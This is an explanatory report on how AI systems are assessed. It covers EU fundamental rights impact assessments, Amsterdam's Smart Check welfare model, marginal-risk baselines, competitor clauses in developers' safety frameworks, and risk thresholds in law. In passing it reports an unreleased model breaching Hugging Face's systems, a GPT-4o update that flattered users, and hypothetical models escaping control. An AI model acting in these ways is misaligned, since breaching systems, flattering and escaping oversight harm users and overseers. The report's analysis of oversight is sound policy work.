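Organisations usually assess their own systems, and they have a reason to find them acceptable. Many also don't know how to assess them. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that none of the developers or users interviewed assessed the risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it counted as high-risk. The sample was small, with 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviews ended in early 2025, long before the legal duty begins, so practice may improve.

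Article 27 may not be enough to ensure that a broader assessment finds what scores miss. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) criticises it as self-assessment with few requirements beyond submitting a form. Riehle, in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises the rights agency's conclusion that self-assessments often fall short because assessors lack knowledge and are tempted to do the minimum.

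Qualified assessors are also scarce, Mantelero says in *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, an interview with the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT). He suggests training data protection officers to do the work, which is practical because many organisations already employ one. But he warns in a note for the Commission that assessments built around data protection pay little attention to other rights, so the training would have to teach officers to consider those rights too.

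People can also fill in a form without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist strong and dangerous. The Commission plans to turn its template into an automated tool that is easy to fill in. That will help a small insurer with no legal department, but it will also make it easier for a large one to paste in standard answers.

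Consultation may have little effect if the people consulted have no power. Amsterdam listened to its Participation Council on the details but overruled it on the main question. Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* notes that Article 27 does not require consultation, although the law encourages it for public-sector systems. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, wants meaningful engagement throughout the process and assessments that cover harm to society as well as to individuals. Even a good process may end in disagreement. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which the prospect of a right to appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

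Vague findings are another problem. A statement that the repairs system "may disadvantage vulnerable tenants" is almost impossible to disprove and doesn't identify what the housing association should change. The assessors could instead predict that tenants who telephone will wait at least two days longer than those who use the website, and the association could check this after three months. Such a prediction has some of the advantages of a score, but some concerns, such as how much an unannounced home visit matters, can't be measured in days.

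Long reports also go unread or misunderstood. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short card that sets out a system's benefits, risks and safeguards in plain language. In the study, 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed system, using either the card or a full report. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. A card may help the people affected to take part, but it can't replace the investigation behind it.

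Thorough work also costs money. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total includes building the model, so the assessment alone cost less. If the system had saved €2.4 million a year as planned, it would have paid for itself within three months. City council member Elisabeth IJmker discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet residents in person.

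### Do assessments change decisions?

Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and Amsterdam's is unusually well documented because the city released its model, its test results and its internal papers. The findings had different effects at different stages:

| Stage | Main finding | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, 2021–22 | The council of benefit recipients opposed the project | Dropped some characteristics and continued |
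| Test on recent applications, 2022 | The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others | Reweighted the training data and continued |
| Live pilot, 2023 | More investigations, and bias in the opposite direction | Stopped |

Early findings led to design changes, but only the live pilot ended the project. Groot Wassink said that continuing after a pilot had shown bias would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised the decision. The result therefore ended the project partly because an elected council was watching. A company that ran the same pilot in private could have raised the threshold, adjusted the weights again and carried on, which is roughly what De Koning's team wanted another 12 months to do.

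The city also did not fully record what it had learned. Its register entry, last edited in September 2025, gives the system's status as "out of use" but still includes the conclusions from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the testers' doubts, but the failure that followed led to different rules for later launches. Both cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they do not show how often assessments influence decisions. A better study would follow a large group of planned systems from the first proposal and record which ones their owners changed, delayed or dropped, and why. From December 2027, national authorities in the EU will receive completed assessments under Article 27. If they let researchers see these assessments along with later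 complaints and incidents, researchers should be able to check how many of the harms organisations had foreseen.

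## What should a score be compared with?

Amsterdam ended Smart Check after comparing it with the city's own caseworkers. The caseworkers were the comparison base, often called the "baseline", which is what people judge a score against. The choice of base matters because the same result can look safe against one base and dangerous against another.

Suppose a benefits chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer to 3% of questions. All the figures in this table are invented:

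| Compared with | Error rate there | How 3% looks | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit | 1% | Unacceptable | Is the risk tolerable in itself? |
| No chatbot, so people search the web | 10% | Much safer | Does the system make things better or worse? |
| Trained helpline staff | 2% | Worse | Should it take over their work? |
| Rival chatbots | 5% | Better | Which product should a buyer choose? |
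| The previous version | 2.5% | Slightly worse | Did the update do damage? |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its chatbot makes 70% fewer errors than people searching alone, while a critic could point out that it makes 50% more errors than the helpline.

### How each comparison can mislead

A fixed limit has the advantage of staying the same when everyone else gets worse. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. However, if the limit is on a rate, the total number of errors can still grow with use. A limit can also block a system that is better than what people have now, as it would for the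 3% chatbot if the helpline had closed.

Comparing a system with a world without it avoids that mistake, but people behave differently when the system exists. For example, without the chatbot, 100,000 people might search the web and 10,000 of them might find a wrong answer. If the chatbot's convenience attracts 500,000 questions, it might give 15,000 wrong answers and 485,000 acceptable ones. The number of errors would then rise by half, even though the error rate would fall from 10% to 3%.

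Often nobody knows the error rate of the old process either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the correct outcomes may be unknowable, expensive to establish or slow to appear, especially for long-standing systems that people consider safe by convention. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. The paper therefore argues for assessing the difference between the old process and the new one instead of the absolute risk of each. The bank can at least examine the applications on which the two processes disagree, though it would still miss any mistake that both make.

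Comparing a product with its rivals helps a buyer who has to choose one of them, but the best of them may still be dangerous. Comparing it with its previous version is easy, since the developer can run the same tests on both, but this reveals sudden deterioration much better than slow deterioration, which it detects poorly.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They argued that earlier studies had disagreed partly because each had analysed only some parts of the problem.

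*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. For scam emails, an assessor would first specify the threat, including who sends the emails and to whom. The assessor would then estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters stop it. Next, the assessor would gather evidence of what releasing the model would add, and work out how hard that addition would be to defend against. Last, the assessor would state the assumptions and uncertainties.

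If criminals already send 10 million scam emails a month and filters stop 99% of them, 100,000 arrive. If an open model then lets the criminals send 20 million and the filters work as well as before, 200,000 arrive. The marginal risk is 100,000 extra emails, far below the 20 million that a count of the model's output would suggest. If the model also writes well enough to get 3% past the filters, 600,000 arrive and the marginal risk is 500,000. The marginal risk therefore depends mostly on the filters, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

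Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They expected such findings to change as models and defences developed. Models are now far better at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, so the same six steps could already give a different answer for the cyber example.

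Added risk should be stated in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with heart attacks and shark attacks. If deaths from both rise by 5%, the extra heart attacks do far more harm. For example, if heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill 20, a 5% rise means 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and one more from sharks.

### Ten small steps

The main objection to marginal risk is that the base can move. Suppose a developer compares each release with the one before and accepts any increase of up to 10%. After ten releases, each adding the full 10%, the risk is

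1.1^10 = 2.59

times what it was at the start.

| Release | Risk (start = 100) | Increase over previous release | Increase over start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

The first release adds 10 points and the tenth adds almost 24, but both pass the same test. If each estimate could be 20% too high or too low, a single comparison also wouldn't reliably detect a 10% change.

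The same thing can happen across an industry. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. When models are compared with a post-AI baseline, each one can seem to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper's review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

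This objection applies to a moving baseline, not to marginal risk as such. A developer that compared every release with the same starting point, and allowed a total increase of 50%, would have to stop at the fifth release. European transport regulation has a stricter rule, GAMAB (from its French initials), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. The rule permits no increase in risk, so in principle increases cannot accumulate.

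### What developers do about competitors' models

If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a developer can argue that its own model adds little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that competitors' models could affect their risk assessments.

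OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document by August, after one unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another, Astra, had possibly reached a critical level of cyber capability.

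Anthropic has changed its approach more thoroughly. Its 2025 policy allowed it to lower required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

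The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems look smaller when compared with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may rely on such an argument when the industry's absolute risk is high. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small.

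Some commitments work in the other direction. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. Both commitments require Anthropic to know a good deal about other companies, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

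Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 says that its recommended security levels will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". Meta's 2025 framework uses a stricter causal test, under which a model is critical only if the threatened event "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each enable the same attack, then on a literal reading neither would be critical, because the attacker could use the other.

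One argument for such clauses is that a single company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Another argument is candour. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

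The factual claim behind the clauses is harder to defend. Williams and colleagues note that a company would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, when companies struggle to measure even their own models. Misusers would also have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. 20 of them know about an unprotected rival model and use it, and the other 80 give up when a well-known model refuses. If the well-known model drops its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 20 to 100.

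For accidents, the argument is weaker still. A second chatbot that gives dangerous health advice reaches people the first did not. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, no matter how similar the models are.

Williams and colleagues compare the reasoning to the case of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so its mine made no difference, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage but does not prevent it, since one careless developer could still lead all the careful ones to lower their safeguards to just above its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a similar spiral,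 in which each company is reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

These clauses permit a company to continue but do not require it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

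Driverless cars have one of the best-developed comparisons with humans, because crashes are recorded for both. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. Compared with human benchmarks for the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

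Such figures mean little unless the human miles resemble the car's. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles on motorways and 4 on streets, and drive the same number of miles on each, so their average is 2.5. A driverless car that uses only streets and has 3 injury crashes per million miles looks worse than the average driver, although it is safer than human drivers on the same streets. Kusano and colleagues therefore used human crashes on surface streets and adjusted for where in each city the taxis drove.

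They also had to compare crashes of the same severity. US rules require driverless-car companies to report even minor collisions, which human drivers often leave unreported. The US road safety agency has estimated that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, so 100 recorded damage-only crashes would represent 250 actual ones, and 100 recorded injury crashes about 147. Human drivers look too safe if the comparison doesn't correct for this, but too large a correction makes the driverless cars look too safe. Serious crashes are less likely to go unrecorded, so this problem affects them less, but there are far fewer of them to compare.

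Deaths are rarer again. Americans suffered about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.7 deaths on average, and there would be a 49% chance of none at all, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have a perfect record. The miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet beats the human rate are lowest if it has no such events:

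| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash (rate invented above) | 4 per million miles | 0.75 million |
| Death | 1.26 per 100 million miles | 238 million |

Showing that a fleet's death rate was 20% lower than the national rate would take roughly 4 billion miles of driving, because a statistician would have to distinguish about 43 deaths from an expected 54. The national rate includes rural roads and motorways, so a rate matched to the fleet's own roads would differ. By the time a company has driven that far, it will have changed its software many times, and the early miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current version is.

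Waymo's own staff made the comparison, but small errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain such a large reported gap in serious injuries. People can still disagree about which human drivers the cars should beat, because the average includes drunk and exhausted ones. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis may reasonably use the average, since those drivers are on its roads, but a passenger whose usual taxi driver is sober and experienced may want a stricter comparison.

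### Human comparison groups in AI tests

Most AI evaluations have no equivalent of the crash records, so researchers have to recruit and test people to get a human baseline. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that these baselines are often too weak to support claims that a model outperforms people. They recommend more careful design and fuller reporting, and provide a checklist.

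A researcher comparing a model with people should decide which population the claim is about, recruit enough people to represent it, and give them and the model the same questions under comparable conditions. The researcher should also report who took part, their training and incentives, and how uncertain the result is. Otherwise, readers could take "better than a doctor" to mean better than practicing physicians when the model was compared with only six medical students.

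Comparable conditions are hard to arrange. On the virology test, experts had a time limit, while the novices using AI had ample time. Models can also make many attempts. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and comparing those ten attempts with a person's single attempt would favour the model. That unequal comparison may still be the relevant one for a risk assessment if an attacker could try ten times and recognise the right answer.

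### Grades that depend on other systems

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots partly against other chatbots. Evaluators send a system thousands of prompts on hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and count the responses that violate a written standard. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, compares the result with a reference built from small open-weight models:

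| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose a chatbot violates the standard in 1.2% of its responses. If the reference rate is 1%, the chatbot is graded Good. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference with a rate of 0.3%, the same chatbot would produce four times as many violations as the reference and would be graded Poor. With a worse reference rate of 3%, it would be graded Very Good. Its behaviour and its users' exposure to harm would be the same in all three cases. Only the top grade has a fixed limit that does not depend on the reference.

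Relative grades are useful because they tell a buyer whether a product is keeping up with what is readily available, and a safer reference raises the standard without anyone negotiating a new limit. But a buyer can't compare grades from different years without knowing whether the reference changed, and a regulator who wrote "at least Good" into a contract would let whoever picks the reference partly decide what is acceptable. Publishing the violation rate and the reference version beside each grade would solve most of these problems.

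### When nobody can observe a world without AI

Comparing AI with no AI is getting harder because AI is now part of ordinary work. A trial might give one group a chatbot and the other only the internet, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If the researchers block those answers, the comparison group has worse tools than people outside the trial have. If they don't, both groups are using AI, and the trial measures only the difference between a chatbot and a search engine with AI answers.

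Developers can fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This stops the baseline from rising with each release. But even if the old models still run, a researcher in 2026 can't recruit people with the habits and knowledge of 2023. Assessors therefore increasingly have to estimate the baseline, as SaferAI's experts did for cybercrime.

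Switching an AI system off does not restore the situation before it arrived. Suppose benefit caseworkers made errors in 5% of cases before an AI system was introduced. Ten years later, they make errors in 6% of cases with it and, having lost practice, in 9% without it. The error rate with the system is a third lower than that of today's staff working unaided, but a fifth higher than that of staff ten years ago. The first comparison matters to a manager deciding whether to switch the system off, while the second matters to another city that has not yet bought it, because its caseworkers are still in practice.

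An organisation can preserve some of the evidence if it acts before the launch. It can measure how well people do the work unaided, introduce the system later in some offices than in others, and have a few teams keep practising the work without it. The late-starting offices are a true comparison only until their staff begin using chatbots on their own phones.

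## How can a decision use a score without relying on it alone?

Once an assessor has a score and something to compare it with, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, restrict it or wait. A decision criterion is a rule, set beforehand, that specifies which results lead to which actions. Without one, a company that has already spent heavily on a model can find almost any result acceptable. But a rule based on a single score has all the faults of that score.

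### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through growing a virus. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in a million chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A model can cross one without crossing the other. For example, a very capable model may exceed the capability threshold but stay well below the risk threshold if a company gives it only to 50 vetted laboratories.

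Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they concern harm itself and can use the same unit for every danger. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology could accept ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without noticing. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that an estimated level of harm is acceptable after seeing it.

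But they considered risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision, and proposed using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its AI may add at most $100 million a year to expected losses from cybercrime. Its risk model estimates the added losses at $20 million if the AI can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, $70 million at four hours and $240 million at sixteen. The company could set its capability threshold at four hours and require stronger safeguards above that. For each new release, testers would measure how long a task the AI can complete, which is much easier than estimating losses.

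The risk estimate informs the capability threshold here but doesn't determine it, so the company could choose two hours instead if its security staff distrusted the estimate. A risk estimate can also inform the release decision directly. For example, an estimate over the limit could require the company to notify its board or run deeper tests, without automatically stopping the release.

A company that has to stay under a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. The paper suggests asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total. This probably helps, but it also makes it harder to account for steps that tend to succeed or fail together. There is also no agreed threshold to copy from elsewhere. Depending on the industry and country, regulators accept a yearly chance of a 1,000-death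 accident of anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### What developers have written down

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. No developer stated its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI and xAI gave figures for severity but not for the probability they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

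The missing probability matters because two disasters can both meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm yet differ greatly in expected deaths. For a disaster that would kill 5,000 people, a 1% yearly chance means 50 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million yearly chance means 0.005.

The policies also set no measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to break them. OpenAI set one of the few exact thresholds, for self-improvement. A model would reach it if, for several months, it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

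Stelling and colleagues judged only what the policies contained, and a company may do more in private or fail to do what it has promised. Their standard is demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their overall scores, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, depend on weights they chose, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed. The finding about missing probabilities is more reliable than the ranking because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

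A developer accepts some level of risk each time it releases a model, and if it doesn't disclose that level, outsiders can't tell when it rises. This is a reason to state a probability, even though a developer could fairly object that the number would be falsely precise when nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten.

### Numerical triggers in law

Lawmakers have preferred numbers that are easier to establish. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for this quantity is

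training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but the model is not banned for exceeding it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number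 of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses several numbers for different purposes:

| Number | Law | What it triggers or defines |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ training operations | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk and the duties that follow |
| 10²⁶ training operations | SB 53 | Which models count as frontier models |
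| $500 million in annual revenue | SB 53 | Which frontier developers must publish a safety framework |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | SB 53 | Which risks count as catastrophic, so that the framework must cover them |

The last row describes the size of a disaster but not its likelihood, beyond requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material", so it is not a risk threshold. A developer that finds such a risk must describe how it will deal with it, but SB 53 sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back. The definition also covers only certain causes, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. Two million frauds of $1,000 each would cost $2 billion and still fall outside it, because they are not one incident. The law does allow fines of up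 to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Training compute is a crude proxy for danger. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs and get much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute, while a large model that only predicts the weather may be harmless. The advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins.

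A crude score is much better for choosing which models to evaluate than for deciding which to ban or treat as safe. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a compute limit flags 30 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If each of the 30 then has an evaluation costing $2 million, developers spend $42 million on evaluating harmless models, but evaluators examine nearly all the dangerous ones. If the law banned all 30 instead, the public would lose 21 harmless models. If it treated the other 70 as safe, one dangerous model would go on sale without being evaluated.

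### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers what happens after scrutiny begins. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers, based at least on what the model can do, including one the model has not yet reached. The developer then compares the model with these tiers, adds a safety margin in case the assessment is wrong or safeguards work less well than expected, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

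The developer may go ahead only if the answer is yes. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

The code sets fairly strict rules for the form of the decision, but it lets the company that wants to sell the model choose the acceptable level of risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that it also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Two developers could follow every step for equally capable models and reach opposite decisions. Some freedom is reasonable because nobody yet knows how to set a sound numerical limit for most of these risks. The developer must at least justify its choice in writing, so the Commission can challenge a margin that looks too small.

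### Risk-informed decisions in nuclear regulation

In 1999 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguished between "risk-based" and "risk-informed" decisions. A risk-based decision depends solely on the calculated risk, whereas in a risk-informed decision regulators also consider other evidence about safety. The commission endorsed only risk-informed decisions, which was sensible after the trouble with its Reactor Safety Study.

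The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, combines a risk score with other requirements when a plant's owner asks to change something. The calculated increase in the yearly chance of core damage has to be small. An increase below 1 in a million normally counts as very small. For an increase between 1 and 10 in a million, the owner must also show that the plant's total is below 100 in a million. Regulators would not normally consider an increase above 10 in a million. The owner must also comply with existing rules (unless it is asking for an exemption), preserve layered defences, keep adequate safety margins and monitor the effects of the change.

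Suppose a nuclear plant's owner wants to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for 14 days at a time instead of 3, and calculates that the chance of core damage would rise very slightly, from 40 to 40.5 in a million per year. Regulators would still ask what supplies power if the other generator fails, and might require a temporary spare. They would also want the owner to track how often the generators fail to start, since the calculation assumes a particular rate. The spare could still provide backup power if that rate were wrong.

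An AI developer could treat a risk estimate in the same way. It could require filters, account monitoring and a way to withdraw the model quickly, even when the estimated risk without them is below the limit. The comparison is imperfect because one clever prompt might defeat several AI safeguards at once. A risk-informed approach also gives regulators more discretion, which they could use to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Written reasons reduce this problem but don't remove it.

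### A worked case

Suppose a developer estimates that a new system will cause $0.7 billion of harm a year, with a 90% uncertainty interval of $0.2 billion to $3 billion. The limit is $1 billion. A rule based only on the best estimate would allow the system.

That would be a mistake if the limit is meant seriously. If the true value is as likely to be above $0.7 billion as below it, and the uncertainty is skewed toward high values because several factors are multiplied together, the harm has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. The high values also pull the average up to close to $1 billion.

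A more cautious rule compares the upper end of the interval with the limit. The system fails, since $3 billion is three times too high, but the developer still has several options:

| Option | Best estimate | Interval | Upper end within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | $0.7 billion | $0.2–3 billion | No |
| Safeguards that halve the harm | $0.35 billion | $0.1–1.5 billion | No |
| Safeguards that cut it by two thirds | $0.23 billion | $0.07–1 billion | Only just |
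| Release to a quarter of the users | $0.18 billion | $0.05–0.75 billion | Yes |

The last row assumes that harm falls in proportion to the number of users. That may be true of harm from bad advice, but not if most of the harm comes from a few determined criminals who would make sure they were among the first quarter of users. The developer could also do more research. If a better study gave an interval of $0.4–0.9 billion, the system would pass even though the middle of the range had hardly changed.

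The main objection to this rule is that it rewards overconfidence. A developer can pass by carelessly reporting $0.5–0.95 billion when an honest range would be wide enough to fail. An outside reviewer can check for this by counting how many of the developer's past 90% confidence intervals contained the true value, which should be about 18 out of 20. Few AI developers have such a record yet.

The rule can also become far too strict if assessors apply it at every step. If they multiply the upper ends of four independent, equally uncertain factors, the chance that the true total is higher than their result is only about 1 in 2,000. They should instead calculate the interval for the total and take its upper end once.

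### Other rules and their drawbacks

The $1 billion limit covers only harm that somebody can express in money. A decision-maker could set separate limits for deaths, privacy and unequal treatment, so that a good result on one can't compensate for a bad result on another. But more limits mean more false alarms. If a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests by accident, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Risks that each fall just below a limit can also add up. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains. Using separate limits and a combined one would catch a single large risk as well as an excessive total.

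Another useful rule is to let a score block a release but not clear one. A bad result on a sound test is evidence of a specific problem, but a good result covers only the harms the assessor thought to include. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. So even if the developer in the worked case lowered the upper end of its estimate to $1 billion, it would still need evidence about harms outside the estimate. This rule gives developers a reason not to test, because a test can only count against them. The tests must therefore be compulsory, and a missing result must count as a failure. The scoring method must also be fixed beforehand, since METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the result can depend on it. Finally, there must be a way to approve a system eventually, such as a written safety argument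 that reviewers have tried and failed to refute.

Qualitative findings can also be grounds for a veto. OpenAI promised something like this after it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts. An unlimited veto would let one nervous tester block a good product indefinitely. A better version might let any tester with a specific written concern delay a release for two weeks. A named manager would then have to fix the problem or explain in writing why the release should go ahead. The manager could still be wrong, but there would be a record that they knew about the concern.

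Scores should also have expiry dates, because a model's risk can change even if its weights don't, as users connect it to new tools and criminals learn to use it better. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Naver promised to evaluate its systems every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, and Anthropic specified both a time and an amount of extra compute. Most of the others promised no regular schedule. Frequent renewal costs money and can become a formality, so it makes sense to renew scores more often for models that are changing fast than for a stable system that ranks repair requests.

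Outside review is the main check on all of these rules. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but evidence that emerged later supported it. A review that only approved or rejected the conclusion would not have identified the problems with the report's evidence.

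However, reviewers depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work. Readers need to know this even though Anthropic made no redactions.

### The cost of excess caution

A rule that blocks a useful system also does harm. Suppose the system in the worked case would bring $2 billion of benefits a year, and the developer could cut the harm by two thirds if it delayed the release by three months. The delay would forgo $500 million in benefits but also avoid three months of harm. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the true level of harm:

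| True harm without safeguards, per year | Net cost of the delay | Harm prevented per year afterwards | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
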